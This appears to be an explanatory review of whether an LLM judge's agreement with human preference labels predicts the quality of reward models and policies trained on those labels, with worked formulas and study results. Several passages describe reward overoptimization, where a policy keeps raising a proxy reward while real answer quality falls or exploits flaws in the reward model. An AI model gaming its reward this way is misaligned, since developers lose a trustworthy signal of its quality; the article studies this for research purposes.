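# Whether a judge's agreement with human preferences predicts the quality of reward models trained on its labels

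## What is judge–human agreement, and what is it used to predict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons between answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from those marks to score any answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Human labels cost money and take time, so many developers now have another language model, the judge, compare the answers instead. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

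Judge–human agreement is how often a judge picks the same answer as people did on pairs they have already labeled. Developers usually measure it to check the quality of a judge's labels before training on them. It describes only the labels, while developers care about the language model produced after two stages of training.

### From two answers to a trained policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of AI labels, includes a pair of summaries that makes the stages easy to follow. The task is to summarize a Reddit post by someone who adopted two kittens from an agency. The kittens had caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, the agency had disclaimed responsibility for all vet bills, and the writer asks whether they have any right to get the adoption fee back. Summary 1 mentions the disclaimer, a diagnosis of Giardia two days after the adoption, and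 the question about the fee. Summary 2 is shorter and mentions only that the adopted kittens have a parasite and that the writer wants to know about reimbursement from the agency.

Both answers in such a pair come from language models, often from the supervised fine-tuned model (the SFT baseline), which has been trained on example answers and is the starting point for later training. The judge reads instructions, the post and the two summaries, then writes a short rationale. The developer then records the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next word. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues query the judge again with the order reversed and average the results. If Summary 1 gets 0.7 from the first query and 0.5 from the reversed one, the final label is 0.6 for Summary 1 and 0.4 for Summary 2.

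A label depends on how the judge is run as well as on which judge is used. When Lee and colleagues had the judge always choose the most likely next word, its rationale for this pair favored Summary 1, largely for its coverage. When they let it sample words more freely, it favored Summary 2, and its rationale wrongly placed the Giardia diagnosis in that summary. A developer therefore validates a labeling protocol, which includes the judge, its prompt, the answer order, the reasoning mode, the sampling method and the way of combining outputs.

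The labels then train the reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual build, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For one labeled pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

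$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer labeled as preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability of the labeled preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding ten points to every score would change neither, because comparisons can only reveal differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lee and colleagues keep the label soft, as a probability, and use a cross-entropy version of the loss. With a label of 0.6, that loss is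 lowest at a score gap of about 0.4, so a less certain label trains the model toward a smaller gap.

In the one-line loss, the label only determines which answer is $y_w$. If the judge chose the worse summary, training pushes the scores apart just as hard, but in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, because the reward model learns to reproduce the judge's preferences.

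Next comes the policy, the language model that the developer actually wants to improve. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT baseline, and $\tau$ sets the weight of this second term. For the kitten post, the policy writes a new summary, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring wording more likely. A developer can also use best-of-n, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, by sampling, for example, 16 summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than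 best-of-n does.

The penalty on distance is there because the reward is only a proxy for quality. Optimizing the reward too hard leads to overoptimization, in which training continues past the point where a rising reward means better answers. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning reward.

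In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a language model to write research plans. Instead of using a separate reward model, they had a frozen copy of the original model grade each plan against a checklist. The copy's grades rose throughout training, but from about step 120, grades from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, no longer kept pace, and the team used the version from step 100.

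### Agreement, kappa and the measures further down

Lee and colleagues, who call judge–human agreement "AI labeler alignment", define it as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\big]$$

$D$ is the number of held-out pairs, $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ is the probability the judge's label gives to answer $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^H_i$ is the answer the human chose. The bracket is 1 when the answer the judge gives the higher probability matches the human's choice, and 0 otherwise. The kitten label of 0.6 against 0.4 therefore counts as one vote for Summary 1, the same as a label of 0.99 against 0.01 would. If 780 of 1,000 votes match, agreement is 78 percent.

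A coin would reach 50 percent on such a test, and a judge can do better than a coin without reading anything if one verdict is more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if judge and human kept their overall habits but chose independently. Take 100 pairs in which the human chose the first answer 70 times, the judge chose it 80 times, and the two matched on 74 pairs. By chance they would both choose the first answer in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of pairs and both choose the other in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.62. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.32. Had both split their choices evenly, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and the same 74 percent would give a kappa of 0.48. When a developer shuffles the answers so that neither position wins more often, kappa is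 simply twice the agreement minus one, and it ranks protocols in the same order as raw agreement.

Reward model accuracy is likewise the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test set for reward models, requires a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a mistake. Policies have no such simple answer key, so developers compare them by win rate. Policy A's win rate against policy B is the percentage of prompts on which evaluators prefer A's answer to B's. Fifty percent means the evaluators consider the two equally good. The evaluators may be people or, more cheaply, another language model.

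### Why agreement became the usual check

Developers use judge–human agreement to predict a labeling protocol's effect on a policy mostly because measuring that effect directly costs more. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06, including a repeat query with the order reversed, compared with $0.67 for a human label. They computed agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. At $0.06 each, testing one protocol costs roughly $180 to $240 and requires no training, provided the human labels already exist, as they do in public preference datasets. To measure the protocol's effect on a policy, a developer has to label the full dataset (92,000 comparisons in the summarization case), train a reward model, run reinforcement learning and then pay people to compare the results. Human evaluation in Lee and colleagues' study took about 18,000 individual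 ratings.

Because agreement is a single percentage, it is also convenient for choosing between judge prompts. For summarization, Lee and colleagues compared eleven prompts, varying the detail of the instructions, the number of worked examples and whether the judge reasoned before answering. For each task in their main experiments, they used the prompt with the highest agreement. Training eleven policies to compare the summarization prompts would have taken much more work.

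Papers also cite judge–human agreement as evidence that an automated grader deserves some trust. Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare research plans from the original and the trained model, a study that took 225 hours. The majority vote of a jury of three frontier models agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of 0.297, significantly above chance. The team concluded that automated grading is noisy on single plans but useful in aggregate. For a two-way verdict, a kappa of 0.297 corresponds to about 65 percent raw agreement if the jury and the experts each split their verdicts evenly between the two models, and to about 70 percent if both favor the same model's plans 70 percent of the time.

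That kappa measures the jury's agreement with people, and the jury only evaluated finished plans. During training, the rewards came from the frozen copy, a smaller and more lenient grader. Goel and colleagues compared that grader with other models. They found that having it list a plan's weaknesses first brought its grades closer to those of larger judges such as Claude-4-Sonnet, so they adopted that instruction. The paper therefore uses agreement with people to defend its evaluation and agreement with stronger models to design its reward.

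### Two links and three claims

To get from an agreement score to a forecast about the policy takes two inferences, and they can fail separately.

One use of judge–human agreement is to predict reward model accuracy, on the assumption that labels which match human choices more often will train a reward model that does so too. Both are percentages of held-out pairs, but agreement measures the judge's own verdicts, while accuracy measures those of a model trained on thousands of the judge's verdicts. That model may smooth over some of the judge's mistakes and learn others, so the kind of mistakes could matter as much as the number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias.

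The other inference is from a reward model's accuracy to the quality of the policy it produces. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training writes new ones, which become less and less like those the reward model learned from. Lee and colleagues describe this as the reward model going "stale". Ma and colleagues call the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy a "proxy gap". To measure it, they use the same reward models in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning, then compare the resulting rankings with the benchmark ranking.

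People also rely on the agreement score to very different degrees. The least demanding use is screening, which means not training on protocols that agree with people barely more often than chance. Screening doesn't depend on differences between higher scores, and it would go wrong only if protocols near chance turned out to yield good policies.

Ranking protocols requires agreement to be a more precise predictor. A developer who trains on labels from a protocol with 78 percent agreement instead of one with 76 assumes that the higher score means a better policy. That assumption might hold between 60 and 80 percent but fail between 76 and 78, and the gaps between prompts are usually narrow. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the best prompt beat the plainest by 1.9 points for summaries, 1.3 for helpful dialogue and 2.7 for harmless dialogue. A proper test would train policies on labels from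 several protocols, with everything else equal, and check whether the policies rank in the same order as the agreement scores.

The most ambitious use of agreement is to forecast how many points of win rate a policy will gain for each added point of agreement. A developer would need such a rate to decide whether a judge that costs ten times as much is worth it, and the rate would have to stay reasonably stable across tasks, judges and policies. Lee and colleagues hypothesized the ranking claim, that higher agreement leads to better policies, and tested it by training two policies. They also suggested that small gains in agreement may bring noticeable improvements, which is closer to a forecast but does not give a rate.

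## How well does an agreement score measure a judge?

An agreement score is calculated as if the human's choice were always correct. But people often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a judge is sometimes marked wrong when the human made the mistake, and marked right when both made the same mistake.

### When the human label is wrong

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to compare 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. Two annotators saw each pair and could choose either answer or declare no preference. They chose the same option on 59 percent of pairs and opposite answers on 19 percent. On the remaining 22 percent, only one of them had a preference. The annotators also rated each answer separately at another time. An annotator's ratings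 of the two answers implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60 percent of the time.

About a fifth of the labels in the comparison task were "no preference". This implies that both annotators stated a preference on roughly 69 percent of pairs and agreed on about 72 percent of those. If every such pair has one right label, and the annotators are equally accurate and err independently, each is right a little over 80 percent of the time.

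The effect on a judge's score is easy to calculate. Let $h$ be the probability that the human label is right and $a$ the probability that the judge is right. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

With $h = 0.8$, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74 percent. The 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 6-point difference in score, and even a perfect judge would score only 80 percent. The formula multiplies differences in accuracy by $2h - 1$, so noisier human labels bring the scores closer together. They don't change the order of the judges as long as the errors are independent and the humans do better than chance.

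Inferring the judge's real accuracy from a score is harder, because the answer depends heavily on $h$. If the observed agreement is 74 percent, the judge is right 98 percent of the time when $h$ is 0.75, 90 percent when $h$ is 0.8, and 84 percent when $h$ is 0.85. Few developers know the accuracy of their human labels to within five points.

Correlated errors can make a less accurate judge score higher than a more accurate one. If the judge's accuracy is $a$, the human's is $h$, and both are wrong on a share $c$ of pairs, observed agreement is $a + h - 1 + 2c$. When the judge and the human are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, $c$ is 0.04 and agreement is 68 percent. If the judge is instead wrong on half of the pairs that the human gets wrong, $c$ rises to 0.10 and agreement to 80 percent. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently scores only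 74 percent, though it makes half as many mistakes. When agreement exceeds the accuracy of the human labels, shared mistakes must be part of the explanation.

A judge and a human can make the same systematic error, such as favoring longer answers. This risk is probably greater when another language model supplies the reference labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that pre-trained language models tended to agree with one another more than human annotators did, which they suggest may indicate bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

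### How many pairs a comparison needs

A test set is also only a sample. If a judge agrees with people on 780 of 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, which is larger than most differences between prompts.

Suppose a developer wants to tell a judge with 76 percent agreement from one with 78. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The normal distribution turns those two requirements into the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If the developer tests each judge on different pairs, the number of pairs needed per judge is

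$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.76 \times 0.24 + 0.78 \times 0.22]}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}900$$

Testing both judges on the same pairs is much cheaper. Wherever they give the same verdict, they both match the human or both miss, so the pair adds nothing to the difference between them. If their verdicts differ on 10 percent of pairs, exactly one judge matches the human on each of those. A two-point difference means that the better judge wins 6 percent of all pairs in this way and the other wins 4 percent. The calculation becomes

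$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.10 - 0.02^2]}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

Judges that differ on 20 percent of pairs would need a test set of about 3,900 pairs. Both calculations assume a two-point difference in the observed score. If the judges' real accuracies differ by two points and $h$ is 0.8, the observed difference is only 1.2 points, and the shared test set has to grow from 1,950 pairs to about 5,400.

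If two judges label the same 3,500 pairs, about as many as Lee and colleagues used per task, and their verdicts differ on 10 percent of them, a developer could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points between their agreement scores. Some of the gaps between Lee and colleagues' best and plainest prompts are larger than that, and others are smaller. Picking the highest-scoring prompt from many also favors lucky scores. Under the same assumptions, the highest and lowest scores among eleven equally good prompts would differ by about 1.2 points by luck alone, and the highest score would overstate its prompt's real agreement.

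### What one pooled figure hides

More pairs reduce sampling error, but the score is still an average over the prompts and answers in the test set. *HRLAIF*, a study from Tencent (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5-turbo to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with them on 78 percent of pairs in open question answering, 57 percent in a group combining reasoning, reading comprehension and summarization, 56 percent in math, and 48 percent in multiple-choice questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance with at most 500 pairs.

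The pooled agreement score was 59 percent, but it depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the judge. The same judge would score about 74 percent on a test set with four open questions for every math problem, and 60 percent with the proportions reversed. Li and colleagues attribute the weak categories to the judge's tendency to give higher scores to detailed, attractively written answers even when those answers were incorrect. Having the judge first check final answers against known solutions raised agreement to 82 percent on multiple-choice questions and 80 percent on math. The pooled score rose by almost ten points, to 68 percent, although the quality of the labels for open questions had not changed.

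Developers can also raise the score by cleaning the test set. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13 percent of pairs on which their annotators disagreed most, the share of identical choices rose from 59 to 67 percent and kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. Dropping such pairs is reasonable because their labels are unreliable, but the judge still has to label similar pairs in the training data. If cleaning raises $h$ from 0.8 to 0.9, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time goes from 74 to 82 percent agreement without getting any better. Which pairs are dropped also depends on how annotators evaluate them, since the pairs that were ambiguous when annotators compared answers overlapped little with those that were ambiguous when they rated answers one at a time.

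The answers in the test set matter too, because the policy will eventually write answers unlike them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and collected answers from five policies. They fitted a conversion from the judge's scores to reference scores on one policy's answers, then tested it on the others. The conversion worked for three ordinary policies but overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by an average of 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. A judge's scores can therefore remain informative after a moderate change in the answers but become misleading after a large one. Training moves a policy toward whatever the reward model favors, and a successful test on three ordinary policies is weak evidence about that kind of change.

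### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Some developers have the judge score each answer separately and report how well its scores correlate with reference scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge with a respectable correlation can also pick the best of several answers. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers: two from a Llama 70B model, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won.

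Over all prompts and answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that came from differences between prompts. On some prompts all four answers are poor, and a judge that gives all of them low scores will correlate with the reference even if it can't tell them apart. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of that in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

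Landesberg measures the practical value of the judge as recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery is zero for a judge that picks at random and 100 percent for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent. It picked the best answer on 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for a random choice among four.

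For reward model training, the correlation within prompts is also the relevant one, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg did not train any models and presents the extension to RLHF as an analogy. Developers usually compute judge–human agreement on preference labels by comparing answers to the same prompt, so differences in answer quality between prompts don't inflate it. It still depends on how far apart the answers are in quality. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, the judge's agreement with the reference on pairs that neither scored as a tie rose from 67.6 to 88.2 percent, and recovery rose from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

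Landesberg takes the reference scores as given from an earlier pipeline. Landesberg and Narayan's very similar benchmark used GPT-5 for its reference labels. If Landesberg's newer study inherited those labels, its correlations measure agreement with a model rather than with people.

Landesberg also scored answers to 500 of the prompts with five other judges.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
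|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within prompts for every judge, as Landesberg emphasizes. But it ranks the five judges in exactly the same order as recovery does, while the correlation within prompts gives a slightly different order. A developer who compared these judges on a shared test set would therefore have chosen the right one by using the overall correlation, despite its flaws.

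Overall correlation predicted recovery much less well from one test set to another. With GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49, slightly above Gemini's in the table, but a recovery of 2 percent. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, which is how developers usually run best-of-n, GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of 2.2 percent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so its recovery figure is very uncertain.

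### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 did poorly in the main test partly because it used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5 percent of the time, and the top score for a prompt almost always went to more than one answer. In Landesberg's example, a prompt has four answers with real qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and its expected quality is about 0.74.

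Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had already scored separately, showed it both answers in each pair at once, and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference favored one answer. Pairwise judging gave a verdict on nearly all of these and was right 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

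How a developer counts ties determines whether an agreement score would reveal this improvement. With ties excluded, agreement with the reference rose by only six points, from 75.2 to 81.1 percent. With each tie counted as half right, it rose by twenty, from 60.5 to 80.6. Doubling the second pair of figures and subtracting 100 gives the two recovery rates almost exactly, so in this test recovery adds no information beyond agreement with ties counted as half right. Li and colleagues' category figures leave ties out, and counting them would lower the figures if the judge tied often. A protocol like Lee and colleagues', which uses the probabilities of the judge's next word, should almost never produce an exact tie.

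Reducing ties improved accuracy only slightly, however. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy on those 500 prompts rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Showing the judge both answers together seems to have helped more than using a finer scale.

The 61.2 percent figure is also favorable to pairwise judging, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs match an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, and the judge almost always got those right. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four. In a smaller test, Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3 percent against 26.2 for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6 against 79.8 for GPT-5 on 40. Training labels usually come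 from single pairs, so the test with two answers is closer to actual labeling. But a developer can't assume that a judge with good pairwise agreement will also be good at selecting from a larger group.

### Pairs with no single right label

A short summary and a thorough one are often both acceptable, and the choice between them depends on the reader. The discussion so far has assumed that one answer in each pair is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most validation data come from forced choice, where raters must pick one option even if they would accept several.

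Forcing people to choose between equally acceptable answers can give the worse judge a higher agreement score. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs have one better answer, the other 30 have two equally acceptable answers, and people who have to choose between acceptable answers pick the longer one. Judge A picks the better answer in 63 of the 70 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 30, so its agreement is 63 percent. Judge B picks the better answer in only 56 of the 70 pairs but the longer answer in the other 30, so its agreement is 86 percent. Judge B makes twice as many mistakes but scores 23 points higher because it picks the longer answer when either is acceptable.

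More raters would not solve this. If human errors are independent and $h$ is 0.8, the majority of three raters is right about 90 percent of the time, so extra votes help with ordinary mistakes. With indeterminate pairs, a majority only establishes which acceptable answer people tend to pick. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as

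$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ describes which sets of options raters would accept for item $i$ after careful thought, $E_i$ accounts for lapses of attention, and $F_i$ describes how raters who accept several options settle on one. The result, $O_i$, is the split of votes that the developer sees. An even split could mean that half the raters accept only the first answer and half accept only the second, or that all of them accept both and choose at random. The developer cannot tell which from the votes alone.

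Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, a method they call response sets. They compared this with forced choices on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. The earlier version of the paper measures performance on tasks such as deciding which finished outputs to filter or estimating how many are toxic, so the 31 percent is not an estimate of how much worse a policy would become.

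The same problem affects training labels. If both answers are equally acceptable, the most accurate soft label is near 0.5. A protocol that gives the longer answer 0.99 on all such pairs still gets full credit for agreement if the raters happened to prefer longer answers, and a reward model trained on its labels learns to score longer answers as much better.

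## Did protocols with higher agreement give better reward models and policies?

Five studies published between 2023 and 2025 trained policies on labels from different sources and compared the results. Four used language models as judges. Most of these models were released in 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than today's. The fifth study used a programmed rule to label the movements of a simulated walker. Policies trained on labels with higher agreement were usually better, but the size of the improvement varied enormously, and in some comparisons they were worse.

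### Two prompts for the same judge

A study by Lee and colleagues, first released in 2023, came closest to the choice that developers usually face. Their judge for Reddit summaries was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and their reward models and policies started from the smallest model in the same family. The judge labeled the training pairs twice, using a different prompt each time. One prompt asked which summary was better. The other defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the judge write a rationale first. The judge agreed with people 76.1 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 78.0 percent with the detailed one.

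The reward models' accuracy ranked in the opposite order to agreement. The model trained on the plain prompt's labels picked the human choice in 77.9 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2 percent for the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels. Human evaluators nevertheless preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time. The prompt with higher agreement therefore produced the better policy, despite its less accurate reward model. But this is a single comparison, and a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the better policy. Lee and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

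Some of the 59 percent win rate may reflect length, since people often favor longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts people's choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate a win rate of 55 percent for summaries of equal length. They report a significance test for the 59 percent but not for the 55 percent.

The 1.9-point difference in agreement is probably more than sampling error, though it may be slightly inflated because the detailed prompt was the best of eleven. Agreement is harder to compare with reward model accuracy because Lee and colleagues measured them on different data. They computed agreement on a sample of the training pairs and, for summarization, kept only those on which the annotators were highly confident. They computed reward model accuracy on a held-out set. The reversal might come partly from this difference in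 test sets, if the detailed prompt is better on clear-cut pairs and worse on close ones. Scoring both prompts and both reward models on the same pairs would show whether this is so. The starting checkpoint is a less likely explanation, because a reward model trained on the detailed prompt's labels reached 74.2 percent starting from the SFT baseline and 73.0 percent starting from the original PaLM 2 model, both well below 77.9.

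The filter also makes the judge look better in comparison with human annotators. The judge's 78 percent agreement was measured only on pairs that annotators found easy, while the 73 to 77 percent that Lee and colleagues give for agreement between annotators is an estimate for the dataset in general.

The table shows the main summarization results. Where it gives two win rates, they come from separate comparisons with the SFT baseline.

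| Source of the labels or reward | Agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against SFT baseline | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Large judge, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| Small judge, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Small judge scoring summaries directly | not reported | no reward model | 74% | 65% |
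| Human annotators | not applicable | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |

The repeated comparisons show roughly how noisy these win rates are. The detailed prompt's policy beat the baseline 71 percent of the time in one comparison and 67 percent in another, a gap as large as the one between the two prompts. After correcting for length, the order reversed, with 59 percent in the first comparison and 63 percent in the second. For the policy trained on human labels, the corrected win rate was 61 percent in one comparison and 67 percent in the other. Differences of a few points in the last two columns are therefore weak evidence unless people compared the two policies directly, as they did for the two prompts.

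How Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may also have hidden differences between the labels. From each training run, they took four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the baseline's, read about a dozen examples themselves, and kept the version that looked best. The language model and the researchers could therefore reject versions that had exploited a flaw in the reward model. A developer who kept the version with the highest reward might see larger differences between protocols.

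### Larger differences in agreement

Replacing the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small lowered agreement by 15.3 points, from 78.0 to 62.7 percent. Reward model accuracy fell by less, 7.8 points, and the policy's win rate against the baseline fell by only three points, from 71 to 68 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.07). After length correction, both policies had a win rate of 59 percent.

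The small judge's reward model was also more accurate than the judge, at 66.4 against 62.7 percent, although the test sets differ. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out some of their random errors. Position bias may also have contributed. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the summaries, the small judge picked the same position both times on 56 percent of pairs, compared with 18 percent for the large judge. Averaging these conflicting verdicts tends to produce a soft label near 0.5, which has little effect on the reward model. But the agreement score gives that label the same weight as a confident one, so many of the small judge's mistakes may have been less harmful than its score suggests. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

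The small judge produced an even better policy without a reward model. When it scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, the policy beat the baseline 74 percent of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred this policy to the one trained with the small judge's reward model 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after length correction. The same language model thus produced policies of different quality depending on whether it trained a reward model or scored summaries directly, so its pairwise agreement of 62.7 percent could not have predicted which policy would be better.

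In other studies, lower agreement had a clearer cost. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator in which researchers could try out training methods without paying human annotators. Their SFT baseline, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. They then labeled the pairs in three ways:

- Crowdworkers chose the better answer.
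- GPT-4 chose the better answer using one fixed prompt.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models and various prompts, chose the better answer, and the researchers flipped 25 percent of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65 percent of pairs, almost as often as another human did (66 percent). The simulated pool also reached 65 percent before the flips. Flipping a quarter of its verdicts would lower this to about 57.5 percent (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

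Dubois and colleagues trained policies on each set of labels with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. People compared the policies' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50 percent of the time, the one trained on the noisy labels 43 percent, and the SFT baseline 44 percent. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the seven-point difference between the two trained policies is unlikely to be chance. Training on the noisy labels apparently produced no improvement over the SFT baseline. Random flips aren't biased toward any kind of answer, so they should matter less as the dataset grows, but 10,000 pairs were evidently too few to offset them.

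The noisy labels also led to overoptimization. When Dubois and colleagues trained for longer, or sampled up to 1,024 answers in best-of-n, win rates rose and then fell with both the human and the noisy labels, but kept rising with GPT-4's labels. They then tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent, and 25 percent was the lowest rate at which the win rate eventually fell. They attribute the decline mainly to random variation in the labels. The noisy annotator was therefore the better simulator for their purposes because it reproduced the overoptimization seen with human labels, although its labels were worse for training a finished policy.

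GPT-4's rising curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 also evaluated the policies trained on its labels. If it favored an irrelevant feature when labeling, it probably favored the same feature when evaluating, so a policy that overdid that feature would appear to keep improving. People evaluated a policy trained on GPT-4's labels only at training step 30, so the experiment can't show whether they would have seen a decline later.

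*AlpacaFarm* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between results in its simulator and results with human feedback, across training methods and existing models. This supports using the simulator to choose between methods such as PPO and best-of-n, but it is little evidence about which labels to train on.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence for agreement as a predictor. It used two newer judges, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o's labels produced a reward model that was 5.6 points more accurate and a policy with a higher win rate against the SFT baseline, 59.2 percent compared with 56.4 percent for GPT-4o mini.

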